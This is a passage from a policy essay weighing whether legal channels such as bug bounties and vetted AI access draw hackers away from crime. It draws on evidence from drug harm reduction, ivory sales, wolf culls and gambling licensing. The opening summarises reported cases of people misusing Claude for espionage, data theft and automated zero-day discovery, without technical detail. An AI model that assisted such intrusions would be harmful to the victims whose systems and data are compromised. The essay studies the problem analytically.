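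Individual cases give a better idea of motives. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they cannot show how common each motive is. One actor, whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used Claude against Ukrainian and European governments. A French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) broke into a campaign platform and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Neither seems likely to have accepted a permitted activity instead. The hacktivist also used access keys stolen from paying customers for a month, and so had little need to apply for any account.

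Criminals who want money could take legal work instead, but it often pays much less. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, 90 of the 115 hunters who gave their yearly bounty income earned less than $30,000. One Russian-speaking actor in Anthropic's cases tried to make $1.5 million to $2.5 million from data stolen from a single victim. Most extortion attempts presumably bring in far less than the criminal hopes, and a bounty carries no risk of prison. Even so, a bounty programme is more likely to win over someone who makes a modest income from crime than a successful extortionist.

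### Legal careers alongside illicit work

Some people seek legal security work while also hacking illicitly. Anthropic tracked a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, as GTG-10007. Two were undergraduates, and one had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive cyber role at another, QiAnXin. Meanwhile the group targeted about fifty organisations, took students' personal data from an education company and got into a retailer's production systems. It also used Claude to search security products for unknown flaws, and one automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

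The group's actions are hard to explain by a single motive. Some of its intelligence gathering matched the Chinese state's priorities, but its hands-on break-ins hit only victims inside China. At least one member already had ties to the legal profession but still took part in the operation.

Legal and illicit hacking use the same skills, so practising one can make someone better at the other. A collection of working exploits might even help someone get an offensive security job. Legal work also leaves plenty of free time, as more than half the bounty hunters surveyed by Akgul and colleagues spent no more than ten hours a week on it. Supervisors who monitor people only on a programme's own systems will not see what they do elsewhere. The same worry arose about former Soviet weapons scientists whom Western governments paid to do civilian research. A person can also take both legal and illicit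 money from the same victims. One extortionist in Anthropic's cases claimed to have collected bounties from companies he had robbed.

People sometimes take a legal job before they turn to cybercrime. The National Crime Agency thinks it unlikely that people take jobs in order to commit cybercrime, but likely that some employees turn to it when their work gives them the skills and access. A legal channel that trains newcomers can therefore create a few such offenders. Enrolment in a legal channel is also a poor measure of switching, because a hacker who takes a legal job may give up only part of the illicit work.

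### People who cannot switch

Many others would gladly switch but are excluded by the rules that keep a legal channel safe. Age is the most obvious obstacle. The National Crime Agency considers it a "realistic possibility" (a probability of 40 to 50 per cent on its scale) that most young British offenders first break the law between the ages of 13 and 17. An adults-only programme turns them away when they are probably easiest to redirect, and some will have a criminal record by the time they are old enough to apply.

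That record can then keep them out of any programme that vets its users. Even Hack_Right is for first-time offenders.

Rules based on nationality exclude people regardless of what they have done. The American licensing order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models applied to both honest foreign engineers and spies. Sanctions can also prevent a company from paying a bounty to a hacker who has found a real flaw and wants to sell it legally. People excluded in these ways still have their skills and can sell them to illicit buyers, who don't follow such rules.

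### Estimating the share that switches

Estimating d requires four numbers for each motive: its share of total harm (w), the share of that harm caused by people the channel would admit (e), the share of those people who would join (u), and the share of their illicit harm that joining would prevent (r). Multiplying the four gives the motive's contribution to d, which is the sum of all the contributions.

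1. Collect recent cases from account bans, prosecutions and incident reports. Sort them by motive and weight them by damage to get w. Treat the result as rough, since such records include only people whom somebody caught.
2. Apply the channel's real admission rules to each case to get e. Count minors, people with records and people in excluded countries as ineligible if the rules exclude them.
3. Invite some eligible people and count how many accept, to get u. The police or an AI developer could do this with people they have already warned. A survey of existing members cannot replace it.
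4. Follow those who join and a similar group who received no offer, and compare their later offences to get r. Without a comparison group, use a wide range.
5. Do the calculation twice, once with pessimistic values and once with optimistic ones.

The values below are invented, except for the optimistic r of 0.95. That value is based on the National Crime Agency's reoffending figure and assumes that everyone who stopped did so because of the programme.

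| Motive | Case | w | e | u | r | Contribution to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and status | Low | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0006 |
| Curiosity and status | High | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.0684 |
| Money | Low | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| Money | High | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| Politics and state orders | Low | 0.40 | any | 0 | any | 0 |
| Politics and state orders | High | 0.20 | any | 0 | any | 0 |

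The value of d is about 0.1 per cent in the low case and about 7.8 per cent in the high case. In the earlier worked example, with k at 1, d had to reach 10 per cent to offset the harm from newcomers and leaks, so the channel would increase harm in both cases. Nearly all the switching in the high case comes from people who hack out of curiosity or for status. If admitting supervised teenagers raised e for the curiosity and status group from 0.60 to 0.90, d would rise to about 11 per cent. That would make the channel worthwhile, provided the teenagers did not bring more recruitment or leaks.

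## What supervised and prescribed drug use did to illicit use

Nobody has followed enough hackers through a legal channel to say how many switch to legal work. Heroin users are easier to study because many attend clinics for years and leave medical records. Researchers have also studied people who lived near drug services but never used them. Of the services they have studied, only heroin-assisted treatment and British Columbia's "safer supply" of prescribed opioids give users a legal drug to switch to.

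### Supervised consumption rooms

Staff in consumption rooms treat overdoses with oxygen or naloxone, a drug that quickly reverses the effects of opioids. Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 and reported no deaths (Garipy, Prowse and colleagues, 2025, *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*). The sites saved fewer lives than the number of overdoses suggests, since many of those people would have survived elsewhere. It is harder to tell whether the rooms reduce deaths in the surrounding population.

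The best-known positive result comes from Insite in Vancouver, which opened in 2003 as North America's first officially approved supervised injection site. Marshall and colleagues (2011) compared fatal overdoses before and after the opening, near the site and in the rest of the city. Deaths within 500 metres fell by 35 per cent. A review of earlier reviews, *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, reports this figure but rates the certainty of the evidence on such sites as low or very low.

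The fall in deaths may be too large for Insite to explain alone. In the early 2000s, only about 5 per cent of injections in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside took place under supervision. If those injections were as dangerous as the rest, supervising them could have prevented only about 5 per cent of deaths. Insite could explain the whole fall only if it attracted the people most likely to die or changed how its clients injected elsewhere. Otherwise, something else must have contributed to the fall.

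Reviewers disagree about Sydney's site, which opened in 2001. The review of reviews reports that deaths nearby fell from about four a month to one, while Garipy and colleagues cite an analysis that found no change. Both may be right, because heroin became scarce throughout Australia around that time and deaths also fell in many places without a site.

Garipy and colleagues looked for studies of supervised drug-use sites from the years after 2016, when fentanyl, an opioid up to 50 times as potent as heroin, was driving up deaths across North America. They found six, all Canadian. The two with proper comparison groups found no province-wide effect on deaths. In British Columbia, areas that opened sites had 0.08 fewer deaths per 100,000 people a month than similar areas without them, with a confidence interval from 0.23 fewer to 0.09 more. That study left out the Downtown Eastside, where deaths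 were highest, because nowhere else was comparable. In Ontario, extra capacity made no measurable difference overall, though it was associated with fewer deaths around London and Thunder Bay.

Some studies of smaller areas had more encouraging results, though none had a proper control group. Edmonton had about six fewer deaths a month after its sites opened, but deaths barely changed in Lethbridge and Red Deer. Toronto neighbourhoods within 500 metres of a site had 67 per cent fewer overdose deaths in early summer 2019 than two years before.

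The local and provincial results may differ because the sites covered so little drug use. Ontario's sites supervised less than 1 per cent of risky drug use in the province, and most people who die of an overdose are using alone at home. A service of that size could save every visitor without visibly changing the provincial death rate. It would probably not reduce illicit use either, since visitors still buy their drugs from dealers.

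Neighbours of supervised consumption sites usually worry more about crime. *Overdose Prevention Centers, Crime, and Disorder in New York City* (Chalfin, del Pozo and Mitre-Becerril, 2023) compared changes in crime around the first two officially approved American sites, which opened in November 2021, with changes around 17 needle exchanges that had no consumption room. Reported violent crime fell by 7.8 per cent relative to the comparison areas and property crime rose by 2.1 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. With only two sites, the study could not rule out that property crime had risen by about a quarter.

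The police also changed their behaviour. The city wanted clients to be able to visit without police interference, and drug arrests near the sites fell by 83 per cent. Officers who make fewer stops may also record fewer crimes. Emergency calls from the public are less affected by this, and calls about crime fell by 16 per cent in the wider neighbourhood. However, police had been making about 18 drug arrests a month near each new site, compared with about one near each comparison site, and arrests might have fallen from such a high level anyway.

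After the sites opened, police largely stopped arresting people for drugs in the surrounding streets, whether or not those people were clients. This could have given dealers cover, but Chalfin and colleagues found no sign that crime increased.

### Needle exchange and naloxone

Needle exchanges give people sterile syringes to reduce the spread of infection, but don't supervise injections. Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, compared 79 American counties where exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. After exchanges opened, new HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2 per cent, but deaths involving opioids rose by 21.6 per cent, or about three more a year in each county. The rise in deaths was largest in rural and poor counties, and in those that opened exchanges after fentanyl reached the United States in 2013.

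Packham starts from MacCoun and Reuter's equation but lets the number of users depend on how costly and dangerous they expect injecting to be. Free equipment lowers that cost. At a syringe exchange, users may also meet one another and people who sell stronger drugs. Few visitors seem to go on to treatment. At one exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, 1 per cent accepted a referral.

In *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real-world drug environments*, McKenna argues that Packham may have reversed cause and effect. If health workers opened syringe exchanges because they saw fentanyl arriving, deaths would have risen there anyway. McKenna adds that some exchanges operated unofficially before their recorded opening dates, and that exchanges that closed are missing from the data.

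Packham partly answers this. Deaths were not already rising faster in these counties before the exchanges opened, and she found only two closures. Deaths still rose by at least 14 per cent when she compared the counties with their neighbours, which fentanyl probably reached at about the same time. She also ran the analysis in 105 ways. Every version showed an increase, and 76 of the increases were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. However, many versions of an analysis can share the same flaw, and fentanyl did not reach every county at the same time. The increase in deaths is therefore a serious warning but not an established finding.

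The estimated fall in HIV also looks too large. Injecting accounts for nearly 10 per cent of American HIV cases on average. Lambdin, Bluthenthal and colleagues (2020), in *Overdose Education and Naloxone Distribution Within Syringe Service Programs*, cite a 58 per cent reduction in new infections among people who inject. That would lower total diagnoses by only about 6 per cent in an average county, though the effect could be larger where injecting is common. Lambdin and colleagues also cite a 2013 survey in which only 55 per cent of exchanges had a naloxone programme, so Packham's estimate may not apply to exchanges that now hand out naloxone with syringes.

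Naloxone allows a clearer test of moral hazard because it makes an overdose less deadly without supplying drugs or needles. American states made it easier to obtain at different times, and Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, used these differences in timing to estimate the laws' effects. They found 15 per cent more opioid-related emergency-room visits and 30 per cent more opioid-related theft in cities, and no change in deaths on average, although deaths rose by 14 per cent in the Midwest.

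Even if these figures were right, they would not prove that naloxone made people take greater risks. Someone whom naloxone saves can overdose again, which could by itself raise emergency visits. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from greater risk-taking. In the conclusion of the 2022 journal version, they also gave naloxone "a clear and important role in harm-reduction".

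Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, re-examined the study and found incorrect dates for the laws, invalid statistical tests and search data whose origin he could not verify. After correcting these problems, he found that the laws did not increase opioid admissions to emergency rooms, a result he calls "a very precise zero" in Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper*. Other studies, cited in *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*, found 9 to 14 per cent fewer overdose deaths after such laws, a benefit that the result on admissions cannot show by itself. There is now little reason to think that naloxone makes drug users take greater risks.

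### Heroin-assisted treatment

The best evidence of switching comes from heroin-assisted treatment. A patient who gets pharmaceutical heroin from a nurse every day has less reason to buy it on the street and less need to steal to pay for it. Researchers tested this in randomised trials with long-term users in Geneva (Perneger and colleagues, 1998) and England (Strang and colleagues, 2010). The Geneva comparison group had conventional treatment while waiting for a place, and the English comparison groups received methadone, a longer-acting substitute, by mouth or by injection. In both trials, patients on prescribed heroin used much less street heroin than the others, and the Geneva trial also found less crime among them.

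Randomisation matters because people often seek treatment when their lives are at their worst, and many would improve anyway. But the patients knew which drug they were getting, and those who hoped for heroin but did not get it may have made less effort. The trials also lasted months, while heroin addiction can last decades. They show that a legal supply can replace much of the illegal supply for these patients, but cannot establish whether a legal supply attracts new users.

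In a 2006 paper in *The Lancet*, Carlos Nordt and Rudolf Stohler reported that the number of new heroin users in the canton of Zurich fell to a quarter of its earlier level within a decade. Critics had predicted that treating heroin use as a medical matter would bring in new users. The researchers looked at when people had started to use heroin regularly. Swissinfo's *Heroin loses its attraction* reports that they had this information for 7,256 people, 76 per cent of those who received substitution treatment in the canton between 1991 and March 2005. The researchers write that nobody had observed so large a fall anywhere else, in a passage quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Decline in Incidence of Heroin Use*.

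Nordt's explanation was that people had come to see heroin use as an illness that needs a doctor and heroin as a "loser drug". That may be part of it, but the timing does not fit heroin prescribing well. Across Switzerland, the number of people starting regular use peaked at about 3,675 a year around 1990, four years before doctors began to prescribe heroin, and had fallen to about 1,000 by 2001. The rise and fall happened in every canton, including those without open drug scenes like Zurich's. Most patients in substitution treatment received methadone rather than heroin, so the study is about medical treatment in general.

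The paper mentions two other explanations, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Heroin-Assisted Treatment and Decline in Problematic Heroin Use*. Heroin use spreads among friends and slows when users run out of friends willing to try it. Younger people may also have stayed away because they had seen what the drug did to the previous generation. A treatment register also misses people who started recently and have not yet sought help, so the figures for the last few years depend on assumptions about how long people wait to seek help.

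The Zurich data are therefore much better evidence that treatment did not cause large-scale growth in heroin use than that it caused the decline. If treatment had drawn in thousands of new users, they would have been hard to miss, but a small effect could still be hidden in the general fall. Treatment might also recruit users indirectly, by taking customers away from dealers and so making street heroin cheaper. Nordt and Stohler (2009) later took up this concern in *Low-threshold methadone treatment, heroin price, police activity and incidence of heroin use*.

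### Safer supply in British Columbia

In March 2020, British Columbia began letting doctors and nurse practitioners prescribe pharmaceutical opioids to people at high risk of overdose. The aim was to replace street drugs that might contain fentanyl with pills of known strength. Patients could receive up to 14 tablets of hydromorphone, an opioid painkiller, every day, and the prescriber decided whether anyone had to watch them take the pills. That discretion set the policy apart from heroin-assisted treatment, in which patients generally take the drug at the clinic.

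*British Columbia's Safer Opioid Supply Policy and Opioid Outcomes* (Nguyen, Mital and colleagues, 2024) compared the province with Manitoba and Saskatchewan, which had no such policy. Over the first two years, hospital admissions for opioid poisoning rose by 63 per cent relative to the other two provinces, but there was no statistically significant change in deaths. *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* (Nguyen, Mital and colleagues, 2025) used six comparison provinces and data up to the end of 2023, and estimated that admissions rose by 33 per cent under safer supply alone.

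The estimate for deaths is too imprecise to show whether the policy raised or lowered them. Before the policy, about 4.5 people per 100,000 died each quarter. The 2025 estimate is an increase of about 1, but its confidence interval runs from 3 fewer deaths to 5 more, so the policy could have cut deaths by two thirds or more than doubled them.

People who received the prescriptions seem to have done better. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study by Slaunwhite and colleagues, which matched recipients with similar people who had no prescription and found a lower risk of death among the recipients. The two findings can both be true, because a policy can protect patients and harm people who buy or share their pills. Matching is weaker evidence than randomisation, because people who get and keep a prescription may be more stable in ways that medical records do not capture.

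Leakage, which drug researchers call "diversion", could have increased admissions in two ways. Some patients sold their tablets to buy fentanyl, and some of the tablets may have reached people with no tolerance to opioids. Only about 3 per cent of opioid users ever had access to the programme, but its supply was large enough that even a small leak could have reached many people. In June 2023 it had 4,619 patients, who would have received about 65,000 tablets a day at the maximum dose.

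Leaked tablets do not explain the timing well. Quarterly admissions rose from about 5 per 100,000 at the end of 2019 to nearly 9 by the third quarter of 2020, then stayed near that level until the end of 2022. If leaked tablets were the main cause, admissions should have kept rising with the number of patients, which did not peak until March 2023. A change in the street supply during the pandemic fits the sudden jump in 2020 at least as well. Nguyen and colleagues did find a larger effect after the province expanded the programme in 2021, but the estimates for the two periods overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

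In January 2023 British Columbia also stopped prosecuting adults for possessing up to 2.5 grams of certain drugs. Admissions were 58 per cent above their earlier level after this change. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people carrying small amounts of diverted opioids no longer faced charges.

Nobody has measured how much of the prescribed supply was diverted. Global News' *B.C. investigating 'significant' prescribed opioid diversion* (February 2025) reported on a leaked briefing by investigators at British Columbia's health ministry, who believed that a "significant portion" of prescribed opioids was being diverted and that traffickers were selling some abroad. Filter's *Documents Show BC Knew Safe-Supply Diversion Was Negligible* objects that the briefing never defined "significant", and that most of the diverted drugs went to other drug users the patients knew. A hydromorphone tablet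 found on the street may also have come from outside the programme, because 97 per cent of people in the province with an opioid prescription in December 2024 had it for another reason, such as pain.

British Columbia began requiring new patients to take every dose in front of a health professional, according to the B.C. Ministry of Health's *Government provides update on pharmacy investigations, prescribed alternatives* (2025). The ministry had also received allegations against more than 60 of the province's roughly 1,500 pharmacies, and investigators suspected some of them of paying patients to bring in their prescriptions. Pharmacies earned a fee each time they dispensed a drug, so they had a reason to attract more patients. The ministry later set December 30, 2025 as the deadline for moving existing patients to witnessed doses, according to its *New Policy*. Some patients will probably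 find several supervised visits a day too much trouble and go back to dealers, so the rule may reduce the leakage of prescribed drugs but also the number of people who switch away from illicit ones.

### What separates the better results from the worse

| Service | What people take away | Supervised use | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption room | Nothing | Yes | No reported deaths on site in Canada, no clear effect across a province |
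| Heroin-assisted treatment | Usually nothing | Yes | Less street heroin use among patients |
| Needle exchange | Syringes | No | Less HIV, disputed rise in deaths |
| Easier naloxone access | An antidote | No | No reliable sign of riskier use |
| Safer supply before 2025 | Opioid tablets | Not always | Lower risk for recipients, more hospital admissions in the province |

The services with supervised use have the better record, but five services are too few to prove that supervision is the reason. The heroin trials also took place before fentanyl dominated the North American market, and the studies measured different outcomes.

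The risk of letting people take a drug home depends on whether people outside the legal channel would pay for it. Hydromorphone has a street price, so users can sell the doses they take home. Naloxone doesn't get anyone high, so a dose that reaches someone else does no harm and may save a life.

Admitting only people who are already dependent should limit growth in drug use, since a curious teenager cannot easily qualify for heroin-assisted treatment, but it does not prevent resale. Safer supply was also for people at high risk, and dependence gave some of them a reason to sell their tablets, because they wanted something stronger. Whether patients switch from illicit drugs depends on whether they accept the prescribed drug as a replacement, and people used to fentanyl often didn't accept hydromorphone. British Columbia's hospital admissions after 2025 should be a better test of supervision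 than any comparison between services, because the province kept the programme but changed how patients take the drugs.

### How far the drug analogy applies to copyable tools

A clinic can lose only as many doses of heroin as it hands out, and each dose can be used only once. But every attacker who gets a copy of a leaked exploit can use it until the owners of the vulnerable systems repair them. A leak rate that is acceptable for a drug service may therefore be far too high for a channel that supplies attack tools.

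Supervision of drug use is only partly a model for AI access. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can log every request, much as a nurse can watch every injection. But the user keeps the model's answer and can pass it on, whereas a patient who injects under supervision has no drug left to sell. In this respect, giving vetted users a model that writes exploits is closer to safer supply than to a heroin clinic. The equivalent of a witnessed dose would be to let users run the exploit only inside the developer's own test system and leave with only the repair.

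The argument for consumption rooms hardly applies to hacking. Drug users bear most of the risk themselves, so they have a reason to accept supervision, and staff can revive them on the spot. A hacker's victims are elsewhere, and making an attack safer for the attacker doesn't protect them. A legal channel for hacking has to reduce the number of attacks or make potential victims harder to attack, for example by getting flaws repaired.

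Dependence has no close equivalent either. Prescribed heroin can satisfy a patient's craving for the day, leaving little reason to use street heroin, but a legal salary does not satisfy a criminal's wish for money in the same way.

The Zurich result may be the least applicable to bug bounties and AI access. If Nordt is right, new users stayed away because treatment made heroin use look like an illness. Bug bounties and vetted access to powerful AI models make hacking more attractive, since they offer money, recognition and admission to a select group. Zurich's experience therefore gives little reason to think that such channels won't attract newcomers.

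## What legal sales did to poaching, gambling and cannabis markets

Unlike heroin clinics, which supply only admitted patients, licensed sellers of ivory, bets or cannabis serve almost any adult, so they compete directly with illegal suppliers for customers. Supporters expect the legal sellers to take business from the illegal ones, and researchers have tested this in a few of these markets.

### The 2008 ivory sale

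Governments banned international trade in ivory in 1989 under CITES, a treaty on trade in endangered species. In 1999 they allowed a single sale to Japan, but nobody had been counting poached elephants systematically beforehand, so the sale's effect on poaching is unknown. They then set up a monitoring programme in which field workers at 79 sites in Africa and Asia record dead elephants and judge whether poachers killed them. The programme already had several years of records when China and Japan bought 107 tons of stockpiled ivory from four southern African countries in late 2008.

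Hsiang and Sekar used the records to look for a sudden change in poaching. They measured the share of dead elephants that poachers had killed, because a simple count would rise whenever field workers searched harder or elephants became more numerous. Those changes also affect the count of natural deaths, so they largely cancel out in the share. Hsiang and Sekar compared each site with itself from 2003 to 2013 and accounted for existing trends. They looked for a jump because a surprise should cause one, while growing wealth in Asia should raise poaching gradually. The sale to China was hard to predict, since the CITES committee had split six to six on China's application in 2007 and approved it only in July 2008.

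Poachers had killed an average of 34 per cent of the dead elephants before 2008 and 50 per cent from then on. After allowing for trends, Hsiang and Sekar estimated that the share jumped by 13 percentage points in 2008. At a site with about 13 natural deaths a year, that means roughly 12 poached elephants instead of 7, from which they calculate an increase of about 66 per cent. A method based on the number of poached carcasses gave about 46 per cent. When they used only the two or three years on either side of the sale, the jump was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

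Hsiang and Sekar found a similar increase in smuggling. Before 2009, African countries each made about 4.8 seizures of illegal ivory a year. The estimated increase was 3.4 seizures a year, or 71 per cent. Seizures also depend on how hard customs officers look, so Hsiang and Sekar treat this only as supporting evidence.

They also ran placebo tests, looking for the same jump where the sale should not have caused one. Natural elephant deaths did not change abruptly in 2008. Neither did Chinese purchases of gold, jewellery and diamonds, which might have jumped if buyers had wanted ivory as a safe investment during the financial crisis. Poaching of rhinos, leopards and tigers did not jump that year either, although rhino poaching rose fast in Kenya from 2009 and in South Africa from 2010.

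Hsiang and Sekar propose two explanations, new demand and easier concealment, which are the two side effects in their equation. The sale may have persuaded Chinese buyers that ivory was respectable again, and state television later recommended it as an investment. The sale may also have made smuggled ivory easier to conceal. China required a photo identity card for every carving larger than a trinket, but many carvings look alike in a small photograph. Dealers sold the carving, kept the card and used it for a smuggled piece, so the cards became valuable.

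These examples are plausible, but the study measures only the total effect, so it does not show how much either mechanism contributed. Also, the legal ivory did not reach China and Japan until 2009, so it could hardly have hidden smuggled goods or won over new buyers in 2008. If the sale caused the jump in that year, poachers and traders must have acted on news of it. Monthly records could have shown whether poaching rose before or after the July announcement, but CITES would not release them.

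### The argument over the elephant data

The technical advisers to the monitoring programmes rejected Hsiang and Sekar's study. *A statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (CITES, 2016) says that poaching was already rising before the sale, climbing steadily from 2006 to 2011 apart from a brief dip in 2009. The advisers attributed the apparent jump to the weight the study gave small sites. If field workers find only three carcasses at a site, one more poached elephant changes the poached share a lot, yet the study weighted that site the same as one with a hundred carcasses. The advisers wrote that the jump would disappear if each record were weighted by its number of carcasses.

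In a guest post on a World Bank blog, the economist Quy-Toan Do and two colleagues pointed out that 24 of the 77 sites averaged fewer than three carcasses, while seven large sites accounted for 51.5 per cent of all poached elephants. They concluded that the jump was confined to the smallest sites and that total poaching had not suddenly increased in 2008.

Hsiang and Sekar replied in *Evidence should be used in global management of endangered species* (2016). They objected that weighting each record by that year's carcasses gives a site more influence in the years when poachers kill the most elephants there. When they weighted each site by its average count over the whole period, the jump was 12.8 points, compared with 12.9 originally. They had also traced the 2009 dip to a drought that killed an extraordinary number of elephants at two Kenyan sites, which lowered the poached share of the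 total. But weighting substantially changed their estimate of the trend before the sale, which is the other point in dispute.

The advisers had also proposed other causes, including cheaper shipping and a nine-year moratorium on further sales. Hsiang and Sekar answered that shipping costs fell in 2009 and governments agreed to the moratorium in 2007, so neither matches the timing of a jump in 2008. They also said they had never claimed the sale was the only cause of the increase in poaching.

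The reply to the criticism about weighting is fairly convincing, but a single worldwide event has no comparison group, so something else that happened in 2008 could still be responsible for the increase. The study is better evidence against the prediction that the sale would reduce poaching. Even the critics' figures show poaching rising for years afterwards, and neither side found a lasting fall.

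### Wolf culls and poaching

Wildlife managers in several countries have argued that people will poach fewer wolves if the government kills some legally. A farmer who can call in a state trapper after losing a calf has less reason to shoot the wolf himself. Nothing is sold here, so legal killing can reduce poaching only by changing whether people want to kill wolves or think they would be punished for it.

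Chapron and Treves (2016), in *Blood does not buy goodwill*, tested whether legal culling reduced wolf poaching in Wisconsin and Michigan. Between 2003 and 2012, courts and federal officials repeatedly granted and revoked the two states' permission to cull wolves. After accounting for the wolves that the states killed, they found that the population grew more slowly when culling was legal, and inferred that poachers had killed the missing wolves. In their view, a government that kills a protected animal signals that the animal is worth less, or that the government will not enforce the ban on poaching.

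*Correction to 'Blood does not buy goodwill'* (2016) fixed a one-year misalignment in the original paper's data. In Wisconsin, the corrected annual growth rate is 0.17 without permission to cull and 0.12 with a full year of it; in Michigan, the rates are 0.15 and 0.10. The correction raised the estimated probability that permission slowed growth from 83 to 92 per cent.

The study had no data on poaching, and three published rebuttals focused on other possible reasons for the slower growth. Pepin, Kay and Davis (2017), in *Comment on: 'Blood does not buy goodwill'*, calculated from the original figures that the effect was about eight wolves a year, or 1.5 per cent of the population, and found that a model without the effect fitted the data equally well. All three worked for the US Department of Agriculture, which carried out culls for the two states.

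Olson, Crimmins and colleagues (2017), in *Flawed analysis and unconvincing interpretation*, argued that crowding could explain the result, because growth slows in crowded populations and the states had permission to cull mostly in the later years, when there were many more wolves. Some of them had also studied the fates of individual wolves in Wisconsin and found less illegal killing when the state could cull. Stien (2017), in *Blood may buy goodwill*, found that fewer Wisconsin packs had pups in the years with legal culling. Once he allowed for that, the estimated effect of culling on growth in Wisconsin tended to be positive, which would suggest less poaching.

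Chapron and Treves's *Reply to comments by Olson et al. 2017 and Stien 2017* disputes the crowding explanation. Wisconsin's wolf population grew by 16 per cent in the year to April 2016, when it was at a record high and all legal killing had stopped. Chapron and Treves also object that Olson's earlier study relied on discovered poaching, although about half of Wisconsin's poached wolves are never found.

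*Liberalizing the killing of endangered wolves was associated with more disappearances* (2020), a later study that Treves co-wrote, examined Wisconsin wolves with radio collars. When the rules on killing wolves were looser, the risk of confirmed poaching fell slightly, but the risk that a wolf would disappear rose by more. If poachers had become better at hiding carcasses, official records would have shown a decline in poaching while it actually increased. But collars can also fail, so not every missing wolf was poached.

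The best evidence on the other side, that legal culling reduces poaching, comes from Sweden. In *Poaching-related disappearance rate of wolves in Sweden*, Liberg, Suutarinen and colleagues (2020) followed 444 territorial adult wolves between 2000 and 2017. Hunters legally killed 103 of them, investigators confirmed the poaching of 20, and 189 disappeared without explanation. After ruling out emigration, disease and gaps in the survey as the main cause, they attributed most disappearances to poaching. The disappearance rate rose with the number of wolves and fell as legal culling increased, though the effect of culling was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

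Culling did not stop the rise in wolf disappearances. *Ökande illegal jakt* (Sand, Liberg and colleagues, 2020), a Swedish summary, puts the average annual disappearance rate at 9 per cent in 2001–2010 and 21 per cent in 2011–2017. Wolf numbers had 2.5 to 4.5 times as strong an effect on the rate as culling did, so any reduction from culling was too small to offset the effect of a growing population.

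Even that benefit depends on a statistical adjustment. *Modelling concerns confound evaluations of legal wolf-killing* (Treves and colleagues, 2020) showed that in the raw Swedish figures, more wolves disappeared in years with more culling (a correlation of 0.69). The relationship became negative only after Liberg and colleagues adjusted for the size of the wolf population, which had risen almost in step with culling. With only 17 years of data, the effects of population size and culling are very hard to separate.

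Legal killing might also appear to reduce poaching simply because it leaves fewer wolves to poach. *Evaluating how lethal management affects poaching of Mexican wolves* describes a Finnish study that raised this possibility. Poaching was less likely where hunters had legally killed more wolves, but more likely when the government raised the number that hunters were allowed to kill. Both results would make sense if permission encouraged poachers while the hunt itself left them fewer targets, but the researchers did not establish this.

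The wolf studies therefore don't settle whether legal killing increases or reduces poaching, and they give little support to governments that have promised a reduction. They also show that researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same population when most of the illicit activity is hidden.

### Counting the licensed share of gambling

Governments that license online gambling usually track the channelisation rate, the share of all gambling that goes through licensed companies. Sweden opened its online market to licensed competitors in 2019 and aims for at least 90 per cent. The rate was 86 per cent in 2023, according to *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026) by the gambling regulator, Spelinspektionen, and 84 per cent in 2025, according to SBC News' *Sweden channelisation rate falls to 84%* (2026).

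The 84 per cent is an average of two estimates. Blask, a company that sells data on gambling markets, reports a licensed share of 89 per cent from a survey of players and 78 per cent from an analysis of internet traffic. The usual explanation is that players conceal their use of unlicensed sites or do not know which sites have a licence. That fits the figures for online casinos, which SBC News gives as 81 per cent by survey and 68 per cent by traffic, but not those for sports betting, where the traffic figure is higher, at 95 per cent against 89.

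The traffic estimate also leaves out some platforms that combine gambling with services such as bartering and news. These platforms received 35 per cent of all visits to unlicensed sites in 2025. If the regulator counted all these visits, the licensed share of traffic would fall from 78 to about 70 per cent. That would overstate unlicensed gambling, since many of the visitors were not gambling, but leaving out all the visits probably understates it.

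Such differences amount to billions of kronor. Licensed online gambling and betting companies kept 18.4 billion kronor of their customers' stakes in 2025, according to Spelinspektionen's *Spelmarknaden, kvartalsstatistik år 2025*. If that was 89 per cent of the market, unlicensed companies took about 2.3 billion, but if it was 78 per cent, they took 5.2 billion.

In the Netherlands, the licensed share of online gambling depends on whether one counts players or money. The Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, estimated that more than nine in ten players used licensed sites in the first half of 2025, but that those sites took only about half of the money. Both shares were similar in the second half of the year. If 93 of every 100 players used only licensed sites, the other seven used only unlicensed ones, and each group lost the same total, the average customer of an unlicensed site would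 lose about 13 times as much as the average customer of a licensed one.

The Dutch rate by players is therefore a poor guide to the people most likely to ruin themselves, just as a count of drug users is a poor guide to the heaviest users. Dutch licensees must also apply limits to each account. The number of accounts at licensed sites rose to 1.38 million while the number of players stayed the same, which suggests that some players open several accounts to get round the limits. Others may move to unlicensed sites, which a count of licensed accounts would not measure.

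### A rising rate and an unchanged illicit market

A channelisation rate can rise even if illegal suppliers lose no business. In this invented example, unlicensed companies take 100 million a year both before and after licensing begins.

| Stage | Licensed takings | Unlicensed takings | Total | Channelisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before licensing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| A few years later | 400 | 100 | 500 | 80% |
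| Later still | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |

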